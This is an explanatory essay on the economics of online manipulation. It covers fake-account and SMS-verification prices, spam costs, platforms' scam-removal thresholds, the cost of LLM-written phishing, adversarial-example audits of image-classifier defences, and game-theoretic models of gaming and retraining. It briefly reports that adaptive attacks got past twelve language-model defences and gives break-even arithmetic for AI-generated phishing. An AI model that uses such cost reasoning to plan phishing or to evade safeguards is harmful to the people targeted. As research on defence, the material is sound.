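McCoy and colleagues had two years of data on businesses that depended on card payments. This is good evidence that the software trade was contained during that period, but we don't know how long it stayed closed. The changes of bank and the false codes show that attack and defence had not stabilised. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments also limited paid services that knock websites offline.

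Web spam and fake reviews have different payment systems. Retailers, often large and respectable ones, pay the affiliate commissions that fund some review sites, and they could refuse to pay for sales from spam pages. They seem to be a similar bottleneck, but they profit from those sales, so they have less reason to act than a company whose software someone is copying.

### The price of a fake account

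Faking votes, reviews or followers requires accounts, which can be cheap. By 2013, researchers working with Twitter had bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 merchants for around $5,000, or four cents each. If operators had to judge accounts one at a time, a human moderator who costs $15 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each would cost them 12.5 cents per account, about three times what the attacker paid.

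Merchants who sell fake Twitter accounts register them with automated tools, which leave the same patterns in every account. Researchers trained a classifier on those patterns and used it to find millions more fakes. The classifier caught 95% of the accounts it was looking for, and only about 6 in every 100,000 accounts it flagged were legitimate. Immediately after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when buyers received them.

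Two weeks later the figure was 50%. The merchants never changed their prices, but if buyers got no refunds, the cost of a working account rose from about 4 cents to 42, then fell to 8. That is still twice the original cost, though hardly enough to deter anyone who expects to make a dollar from an account.

Google (2015) described the same cycle, in which criminals adapt and resume work after each new safeguard. Google studied how merchants registered accounts in bulk and used what it learned to raise the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40%. An increase of that size stops only attackers whose profit margins were already thin.

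More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025. It tracks what merchants charge to pass the text-message check that many sites require before they open an account. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts would pay $800 for Russian numbers and $49,300 for Japanese ones. Prices differ largely because SIM cards are harder to get in bulk in some countries than in others, depending on their price and on whether the buyer has to show identification.

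These prices also matter for the influence limiter, the reputation system that has to assume a maximum number of fake accounts. A million accounts at eight cents each would cost $80,000, which a determined company could easily afford, so an operator that accepts Russian phone numbers should plan for at least a million.

A site can require something scarcer than a phone number, such as a purchase. Suppose an Amazon seller refunds a reviewer for a $25 product that costs $8 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps 15% of the sale. The seller loses the product and Amazon's fee, so the review costs nearly $12, or about as much as 120 British phone checks. Sellers still buy such reviews because the extra sales can be worth far more. At that price, a thousand reviews would cost nearly $12,000, which might deter a new restaurant.

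### Who bears the cost of spam

The defender's costs are harder to add up because they fall on different people. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Their list of costs, quoted by Hern (2012) in *The economics of spam*, includes wasted time, important messages lost in the junk folder, filtering services, and mail servers with over five times the capacity legitimate mail would need.

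That is a ratio of 100 to 1, which is probably too low because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. Reiley and Rao's working paper *The Economics of Spam* (2012) compares spam with car theft, which is notoriously wasteful but costs society only about a third as much for each dollar the criminal gains.

The ratio doesn't measure the attacker's advantage in effort, because most of the $20 billion isn't spending on defence. The defences had also worked well enough to keep spammers' total income below that of a single mid-sized company. The ratio does show that society should be willing to spend a lot to remove a dollar of spam revenue. Opportunities to do so come occasionally, as in 2009, when the takedown of one large spammer reduced the world's email traffic by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

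No single operator bears the whole $20 billion, so none has a reason to spend as much as the total would justify. Large mail providers come closest because they serve so many people that one improvement to a filter benefits all their mailboxes. Reiley and Rao think these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies.

### What an operator will give up

False positives put a limit on how aggressively an operator will act. Let q be the probability that an item is fake, D the operator's loss from leaving a fake in place, and H its loss from removing an honest item. Removing the item makes sense when

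q × D > (1 − q) × H

An operator that acts only when q is at least 95% is behaving as if H were 19 times D.

Meta banned advertisers only if its systems put the probability that they were running scams at 95% or higher, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Below that threshold, Meta let suspected scammers keep bidding in its Facebook and Instagram ad auctions but charged them more. This raises the scammer's cost, C, and also increases what Meta earns from the advertisers it suspects.

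Reuters reported that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta replied that the internal documents gave a selective picture, that the 10% estimate was rough and far too inclusive, and that the 0.15% figure was a projection, not a hard limit. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

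Outsiders can't determine the true share from this. The documents are still evidence that Meta weighed removing scams against revenue, and the formula shows why the balance can differ from what users would want. A victim's lost savings enter D only if they cost Meta something, through fines or departing users. If Meta had to count enough of those losses to make D five times larger, its threshold would fall from 95% to 79% with the same scam-detection technology.

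Operators may have decided to tolerate some fakes that they could remove, whereas the objection about effort assumes that they do all they can. If they do tolerate some, any limit on the damage depends partly on a business decision, and a new law could change that limit faster than a better classifier could.

### Language models and the cost of judging

Language models have made convincing text much cheaper, but the break-even rule suggests that this matters more for some attacks than others. The personalised phishing emails to British members of parliament cost just under a cent each. At one cent each, a million messages would cost $10,000, but Storm's pharmacy messages earned their sender only about $4 per million. Personalised pharmacy spam would need one sale for every 5,000 messages to break even.

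The sums are very different for an attack that used to need a person. Suppose an attacker takes ten minutes to research and write a phishing email, at $15 an hour, and gets $1,000 from each victim. Each email costs $2.50, so he breaks even with one victim in 400. If a language model writes it for a cent, he needs only one in 100,000. So language models should cause the largest increase in attacks that are valuable but once took too much work to try on most people.

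Judging text has become cheaper too. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had a language model sort tweets and news articles into categories. The model cost less than $0.003 per judgment, about a thirtieth of what they paid online workers, and was more accurate on most of the tasks. At that price, an operator could judge 240 million reviews, the number Google blocked or removed in 2024, for about $720,000. But checking the 120 billion spam emails sent each day in 2008 would cost $360 million a day, so a mail provider would have to use simpler filters first and save the model for doubtful cases.

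Nobody was trying to fool the model in that experiment. Cheap judgments from a model are also useful only if the text contains the evidence needed to make them. Machine-written product reviews apparently don't, so an operator still needs other evidence, such as a booking record.

Expert review still takes a lot of time, and people can use language models to waste it. The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Checking a report can take several people an hour or more, whereas a language model can produce a plausible false one in seconds. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the payments in January 2026, which removed the financial reason for sending false reports but also meant that people who find real flaws no longer get paid.

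## Adversarial examples and defences that failed on retesting, 2013 to today

Many filters in these contests are classifiers that learned from examples. Since 2013 researchers have studied how badly such classifiers fail when someone searches for their mistakes. Most of this work uses photographs instead of spam or web pages, so researchers can repeat the same attack on hundreds of defences and compare the results.

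In 2013 Szegedy and others took photographs that a leading image classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels so slightly that people typically couldn't see any difference, and got wrong labels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original by some measure of distance but is classified incorrectly.

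The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, frog and ship. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, includes an undefended classifier for comparison. The undefended classifier gets 94.78% of the unaltered test photographs right and none of the attacked ones.

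The usual attack first calculates the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change if each number went up or down a little. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats both steps within the limit of 8. Each change is tiny, but 3,072 of them add up, much as a few innocent words did in the spam tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this an instance of Goodhart's law. The classifier's score is a proxy for what the photograph shows, and the attacker optimises the proxy.

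### A round of attack in every training step

Adversarial training has lasted longer than any other defence. In the standard form, which Madry and others introduced in 2017, it looks for the model weights θ that achieve

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, δ is a change within the allowed limit, and f_θ is the classifier. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker who sees the current weights and looks for the most damaging change to each photograph. The minimum represents a defender who adjusts the weights to do better on those altered photographs. The next attack targets the new weights, so every training step is a round of adaptive attack and retraining.

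An invented example shows why each defence has to be tested with a new attack. Suppose a classifier can tell horses from deer by the average brightness of either of two patches in a picture. Patch A always averages 104 for horses and 100 for deer. Patch B averages 140 for horses and 100 for deer, but these values are swapped in 5% of pictures. The attacker can change either average by up to 8.

A classifier that uses patch A, with a dividing line at 102, gets every unaltered picture right. An attack makes it get every picture wrong by lowering horses to 96 and raising deer to 108. If the defender retrains it on those altered pictures, it may learn the reverse rule, that a dark patch A means a horse. The attacker then beats it by leaving the pictures alone. The simulated spammer and filter went through the same cycle with innocent words. Using patch B avoids this cycle, because with a dividing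 line at 120 no change of 8 can move a picture across it. The classifier is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack, which is 5 points lower than patch A's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a fixed method of attack produces a fixed kind of input, which the defender can collect and learn to recognise. Attacks that depend on the defender's current model have no such fixed pattern.

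A round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training, because the attack in each round typically takes ten steps, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained their best model on 500 million images in batches of 2,048, or roughly 244,000 rounds. No spam filter or search engine has gone through nearly that many rounds against an attacker who knew all its rules.

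### Audits of published defences

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of those that outsiders retested were weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none gave a mathematical proof.

Seven of them relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Some, for example, first cleaned up the photograph in a way that had no usable gradient, and others added randomness. These defences looked strong because the standard attack had no reliable direction to follow and failed to find the harmful changes, which still existed. Once Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing gradients, they defeated one defence partly and the other six completely, reducing those six to between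 0% and 9% accuracy.

The published tests had sometimes contained signs that the attacks were faulty. An attacker who may change a photograph without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so if he ever fails, the attack is broken. An attacker who can see inside the model also shouldn't do worse than one who can't.

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Madry's defence kept 47% accuracy, about what its designers had claimed, and the other kept 15%.

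By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test against adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether defences now survived retesting. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences to represent a variety of ideas, and defeated them all. Most were no better than a simple baseline model.

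One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the photograph then makes the output change abruptly, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of one version to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. In other cases, the attack maximised a poor proxy for fooling the classifier, so even a perfect search would have failed. Some designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, and the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone.

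Together the two audits at least partly defeated 20 of 22 defences. That rate can't be applied to all defences, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety. But they made the selection before they knew the results, and the first audit covered every defence of the kind it studied at one conference. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists.

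Defences for language models have also failed on retesting. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

### The record on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has kept improving. RobustBench measures each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the best result on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 points since 2018.

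| Year of publication | Best accuracy under attack so far | Same model on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

About half of the gain came by 2019. In April 2026 the leaderboard still had no entry from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) confirmed in June that the 2024 model ranked first. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in submitting models. They haven't abandoned adversarial training, since *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) still used it and AutoAttack as the standard tools in March.

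This contest comes closer to tracking than any other so far. Classifiers have become more accurate on unaltered photographs and under attacks aimed at each model. But the attacker's limit has always been 8, and the best model still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked photographs.

RobustBench is also a ranking, and a designer can tune a defence to resist AutoAttack in particular. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The model MeanSparse scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, which would have been the record. A retest with an attack adapted to its design cut this to 73.10%, so it ranks second. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still describes MeanSparse as the most robust model, citing the uncorrected 75.28%.

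### How far more computing power can take it

Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the 2024 record-holder, also estimated how far larger models and more data could improve on it. They trained models of eight sizes on different amounts of artificial images and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the model and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but E never does. With unlimited training images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their record-holder used just over 10^21, so the prediction extends about a billionfold beyond anything they trained and could easily be wrong.

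They then looked at why the predicted limit was 90% and not 100%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled their best model, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

This is because some of the attacks had changed what the photograph showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, often because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. If a photograph of a horse now looks like a deer to everyone, a classifier that labels it "deer" hasn't really made a mistake. Without the invalid photographs, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the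 people's to 96.46%.

Three people from the same research team are a very small sample. The attacks were also designed to fool the model, so the people would presumably have done worse against attacks designed for them. Still, the study shows that a benchmark can count a correct answer as a failure if its designers assume that manipulation never changes the item.

### What robustness costs, and what a proof costs

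Robust classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered photographs, as the two-patch example suggests, so an operator would see more errors every day, even when nobody attacked. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or similar design. Among the ten most robust, the gap to the best ordinary model was just under 6 points. Out of 10,000 unaltered photographs, the record-holder mislabels 632 and the best ordinary classifier mislabels 50.

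A RobustBench score shows only that known attacks failed. A certified defence has a proof that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer for a particular photograph. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading approaches, at least for changes measured by straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One of them, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the photograph many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer's lead over the next most common one is large enough, no small change to the photograph can alter it.

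The other approach builds a network whose scores can't change faster than a fixed rate, known as its Lipschitz constant, as the input changes. Suppose no class's score can move by more than 1 for each unit of distance the input moves, and "horse" leads the next class by 0.6. Moving the input by less than 0.3 lowers the score for "horse" by less than 0.3 and raises the next class's score by less than 0.3, so "horse" stays ahead. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that this proof takes only one run of the network and that such networks have become much more capable over ten years.

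Guarantees still reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. A 2020 model on RobustBench has a proof for 32.24% of the test photographs at the usual limit of 8, but it gets only 44.73% of unaltered photographs right. Proofs against smaller changes reduce accuracy less. *LipNeXt* (2026) beat earlier Lipschitz networks on nearly every measure. The exception on CIFAR-10 was an older network, AOL, which got 49.0% of photographs right with a proof against changes of 108/255, measured as straight-line distance with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. AOL labelled only 71.6% of unaltered photographs correctly. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 is a distance about four times as great, so AOL's guarantee covers a much weaker attacker than RobustBench's test does.

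A certificate is containment in the strict sense because it states a bound and proves that no attack of the permitted kind can exceed it. The influence limiter for ratings gives a similar guarantee. Both guarantees depend on an assumption about what the attacker can do. For the certificate, the assumption is that the attacker makes small changes to someone else's photograph.

### Do real manipulators work like this?

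Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly don't need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need this, and couldn't find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will tolerate that to see the fight. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to match. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning, instead of adding the subtle markings that researchers often give as an example.

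*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case from the simple tactics that real attackers use. Apruzzese (2023) says in slides on the work that the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. The team then got data from a security company's working detector for phishing websites. The detector had been unsure about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, and the team examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded it.

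The search found nothing, but that is weak evidence by itself because people can't report evasions they didn't notice. The economic argument doesn't depend on the search. An attacker who can get past a filter with a simple trick has no reason to develop a sophisticated one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see the model or freely test inputs on it, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

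One reply is that attackers don't need gradients to find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments support this, since senders found effective words just by running test messages. Gradients make the search faster, and the operator can slow attackers who lack them by limiting what outsiders can test. Worst-case tests can also reveal a weakness before the operator blocks simpler tricks and gives attackers a reason to use it.

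Both sides have a point, but the objection doesn't show that defence is easier. The standard test gives the attacker too much knowledge and too little freedom. Real manipulators rarely see the model's weights, but they can build a new item from scratch instead of altering someone else's within the test's limit of 8. A classifier can therefore fail the test and still work well enough in practice, or pass it and be fooled by a newly built item.

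### What carries over to rankings

The audits are relevant to operators who want to know a filter's catch rate after manipulators have adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that people who tried to measure this usually overestimated it, even with full access to their own system. An operator's claim about a new filter is more credible if outsiders who stood to gain from beating it have tried to do so.

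The numbers from the photograph tests don't apply to rankings. A limit of 8 on each pixel has no obvious equivalent for a web page, because its owner can rewrite all of it. A limit for rankings would have to apply to something scarce, such as accounts with a real purpose or links from trusted sites. Rankings also lack the fixed labels that make the photograph tests possible. A photograph of a horse normally still shows a horse after its pixels change slightly, but a site owner who rewrites a page to rank higher may also make it better. An operator who treats every such rewrite as an attack will penalise some pages for improving.

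Ranking operators can change their rules at any time, whereas a published image defence stays fixed while attackers study it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender is much better off when the attacker must move first. An operator who can respond to a new trick within a day can manage with a much weaker filter than one whose rules must hold for a year.

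## Mathematical models of repeated gaming and retraining, 2016 to today

An operator choosing how to change its ranking rules has to account for people responding to each change. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists and economists have modelled this process in settings simple enough to solve exactly. They have found conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable rule. In these models, that rule can be a poor guide to quality, and an operator can often do better by not following its latest data.

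### A published rule and the people who respond to it

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could choose pupils by the number of books their parents own, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant sees the rule and changes his features whenever acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Jury succeeds when her decision matches what Contestant deserved before he changed anything. Jury moves first, unlike the filter in the 2004 spam game, which adjusted after the sender had moved. She therefore needs a rule that still works after everyone has responded to it.

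Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $400 to every family, and a book costs $10, so no family will buy 40 books or more. If the school sets its threshold at 100, every family with at least 61 books can buy enough to get in. If it sets the threshold at 139, a family with 100 books buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 40 and won't buy them. The school then makes every decision correctly, even though its measure is easy to fake.

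Honest families pay for this accuracy, because those who own between 100 and 138 books have to spend up to $390 on unwanted books to get a place they already deserved. An honest restaurant is in a similar position if it has to pester every diner for a review because its rivals' totals are inflated. Smitha Milli and others studied this burden on honest people in 2019. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) also cites earlier findings that the best rule for the decision-maker reduces social welfare.

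The school's success also depends on every family being willing to spend the same amount. If some families would spend up to $800, one of them with 60 books could buy 79 more and get in. Raising the threshold to stop them would exclude deserving families who can't spend that much. Differences like this cause most of the problems in the later models.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change splits into one part that depends on where someone ends up and another that depends on where they started, as it does with books. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, can't be found in a reasonable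 time unless two classes of problem that computer scientists think are different are the same.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled what spammers would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, would defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their model of these losses was considerably wrong. This is encouraging, but the spammers' responses were simulated.

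### When retraining settles

Most operators retrain their models rather than solve such a game in advance. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out what happens when they do. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. Gaming is a special case, because people change their features in response to the rule.

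Let θ stand for the weights that define a rule, and D(θ) for the data people generate while that rule is in force. Retraining replaces the current rule θₜ with

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A rule is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back. This is settling in its exact form. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule, from any starting point, if

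ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can move, on average, when people react to a one-unit change in the weights. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.6, ten rounds remove over 99% of the distance.

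If people react more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app forecasts whether a road will be jammed (1) or clear (0), and drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is one half or more. A forecast of 1 keeps the road clear, so the retrained forecast is 0. Everybody then takes the road and jams it, so the next forecast is 1, and every forecast is wrong. A constant forecast of one half would have a quarter of the squared error, but drivers would avoid the road, so retraining would immediately change the forecast to 0.

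In this framework, the best rule is the one with the smallest loss on the data it produces. It generally differs from the stable rule, because retraining treats the current data as given and ignores how the next rule will change them. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. The stable rule is therefore nearly as good as the best one when people hardly react to the rule. However, people probably react strongly where a high ranking is worth a lot of money.

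According to a survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining also converges under suitable conditions when inaccurate predictions make people trust the operator less, and when several operators retrain at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) claims a much broader result, that algorithms with low regret reach stability without such conditions. An algorithm has low regret if it does almost as well over time as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. No single forecast is stable in the traffic example, so a guarantee that covers it presumably lets the operator choose at random among several rules.

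*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), another survey, notes that performative prediction assumes people's data change smoothly with the rule, instead of modelling what they want. This makes the theory very general, but it can't predict how much anyone will cheat without a model of the cheating.

### A worked example with uneven gaming

The next example is in the spirit of Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). A search engine gives each page a score x and multiplies it by a weight b to decide how much visibility the page gets. Page quality, q, has a variance of 1. Page owners' gaming ability, g, has a variance of k and is unrelated to quality.

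An owner who adds *a* points to the score by gaming gains b × *a* in visibility and pays *a*²/(2g). The gain exceeds the cost by the most when *a* = bg, so the page's score is

x = q + bg

People fake the score more when it counts for more. Only differences between pages matter, because the engine can subtract any gaming that is equal across all pages. All the quantities below are therefore deviations from their averages.

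To retrain, the engine takes a sample of pages whose quality human raters have judged and fits the straight line that best predicts q from x. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and q divided by the variance of x. Because g is unrelated to q, the covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + kb². The slope becomes the new weight:

new b = 1/(1 + kb²)

The share of the variance in quality that the score explains is the squared correlation between x and q, which is also 1/(1 + kb²). So the share explained in each round equals the next round's weight. If the engine first fits the line before anybody games, it starts with a weight of 1.

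| Round | Weight when k = 2 | Weight when k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Long run | 0.59 | 0.89 and 0.11 in turn |

When k = 2, the swings die away and the weight settles where b = 1/(1 + 2b²), or 2b³ + b = 1. The only solution is b = 0.59, and the score then explains 59% of the variance in quality. If quality and gaming ability both follow a normal distribution, the worse of two random pages ranks higher 22% of the time. The contest has settled, but there is no tracking, because more retraining will never improve the ordering.

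The weight settles if small errors shrink from one round to the next. Near the resting point, each round multiplies a small error by the formula's derivative, −2kb/(1 + kb²)². At the resting point 1 + kb² = 1/b, so the derivative is −2kb³. Since kb³ = 1 − b there, this equals −2(1 − b). Errors therefore shrink if 2(1 − b) is less than 1, or equivalently if b is above one half. Substituting b = 1/2 into kb³ = 1 − b shows that the resting weight is one half when k = 4.

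Above k = 4, errors grow until the weight alternates between two values, b and c. Each must produce the other, so

b(1 + kc²) = 1 and c(1 + kb²) = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (b − c)(1 − kbc) = 0. The two values are different, so kbc = 1. Putting this back into the first equation gives b + c = 1. The two weights are therefore the solutions of b² − b + 1/k = 0:

½ ± ½√(1 − 4/k)

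These are two different real numbers only if k is above 4. For k = 10 they are 0.89 and 0.11. The score explains 89% of the variance in quality in rounds when the engine gives it a weight of 0.11, but only 11% in rounds when the weight is 0.89.

An engine can avoid the cycle by making smaller changes to the weight when it retrains. If it moves only halfway to the newly fitted slope each time, the weight for k = 10 gets very close to its resting point, 0.39, in three rounds. But the ranking is still inaccurate, because the score then explains only 39% of the variance in quality.

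### Why an operator should underuse manipulable data

Now suppose the engine with k = 2 announces a weight of 0.5 and keeps it there. The explained share rises from 59% to 1/(1 + 2 × 0.25), or 67%. The chance that the worse of two pages ranks higher falls from 22% to 20%.

A still lower weight would raise the explained share further, towards 100% as b approaches zero. But visibility would then hardly depend on the score, and an excellent page would get little more of it than a poor one. Frankel and Kartik therefore judge a rule by the average squared gap between what a page gets, bx, and what it deserves, q. Since bx − q = b²g − (1 − b)q, the gap in this example is

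(1 − b)² + kb⁴

Frankel and Kartik split the error into information loss, which arises because the score is an imperfect guide to quality, and misallocation, which is the extra error from not making the best use of the remaining information.

| Weight (k = 2) | Information lost | Misallocation | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.59 (settled) | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
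| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives 2kb³ + b = 1. For k = 2 the solution is exactly b = 0.5.

Frankel and Kartik proved that the best weight is always positive but below any positive weight at which retraining could settle. At a settled weight, misallocation is zero, its minimum, so a small change in the weight adds almost none. A small reduction, however, makes people game less and the score more informative, and at first this benefit far exceeds the added misallocation. When quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is 15% below the settled one at k = 2, and never more than about 21% below it, however bad the gaming gets.

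Keeping the lower weight is difficult because the operator's own data will seem to support a higher one. With the weight at 0.5, a fresh fit gives a slope of 0.67. Engineers could reasonably conclude that the score should have more weight, and if they raise it, the ranking does improve until page owners respond. Repeated retraining then brings the weight back to 0.59.

Committing to a fixed weight helps much more when k = 10. The gap averages 3.5 during the cycle, which is worse than the gap of 1 the engine would get by ignoring the score and treating every page alike. A fixed weight of 0.32 gives a gap of 0.57. The engine can estimate k without going through the cycle if it compares its current weight with the slope it finds in a sample of rated pages. For example, if the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.67, then k is 2.

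Frankel and Kartik apply their result to Google, whose algorithm should give less weight than the current data would suggest to page elements that owners can easily optimise. They say the same of Amazon's use of customer reviews. An operator with several signals should make the largest cuts to the weights of those that are easiest to manipulate.

Page owners who optimise for Google, however, won't game less if a small search engine gives their keywords less weight, so the small engine should use all the information in the data. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about colleges. Each college has little effect on how hard applicants prepare for a test, so even if every college uses test scores as well as it can, admissions may be less accurate than they would be with a single college.

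Quality and gaming ability may also be negatively related. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that unscrupulous sellers also cut corners on their products, which agrees with the evidence that weaker sellers fake more reviews. Committing to a rule can then help far more. In an extreme case, the settled rule does hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

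The result covers only linear rules and assumes that gaming produces nothing the operator wants. A college that values the ability to prepare for a test, because that ability also helps in later courses, may do better with a weight above the settled one. The evidence is mostly theoretical, though Frankel and Kartik cite a field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) in which estimating a committed rule of this kind was useful.

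### When the ranking itself produces the clicks

Rankings also change their own data without any manipulation, because people click on whatever is at the top. An operator that retrains on clicks might learn only about its own earlier decisions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proved that this need not happen, even when position matters much more than quality.

In his model, the average number of clicks (or minutes watched) for an item is αf* + βh. The stable signal f* is a part that doesn't depend on the ranking, such as the item's quality, and h is the operator's current prediction. The operator retrains with a penalty of size δ on large predictions, which gives

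next prediction = (αf* + β × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

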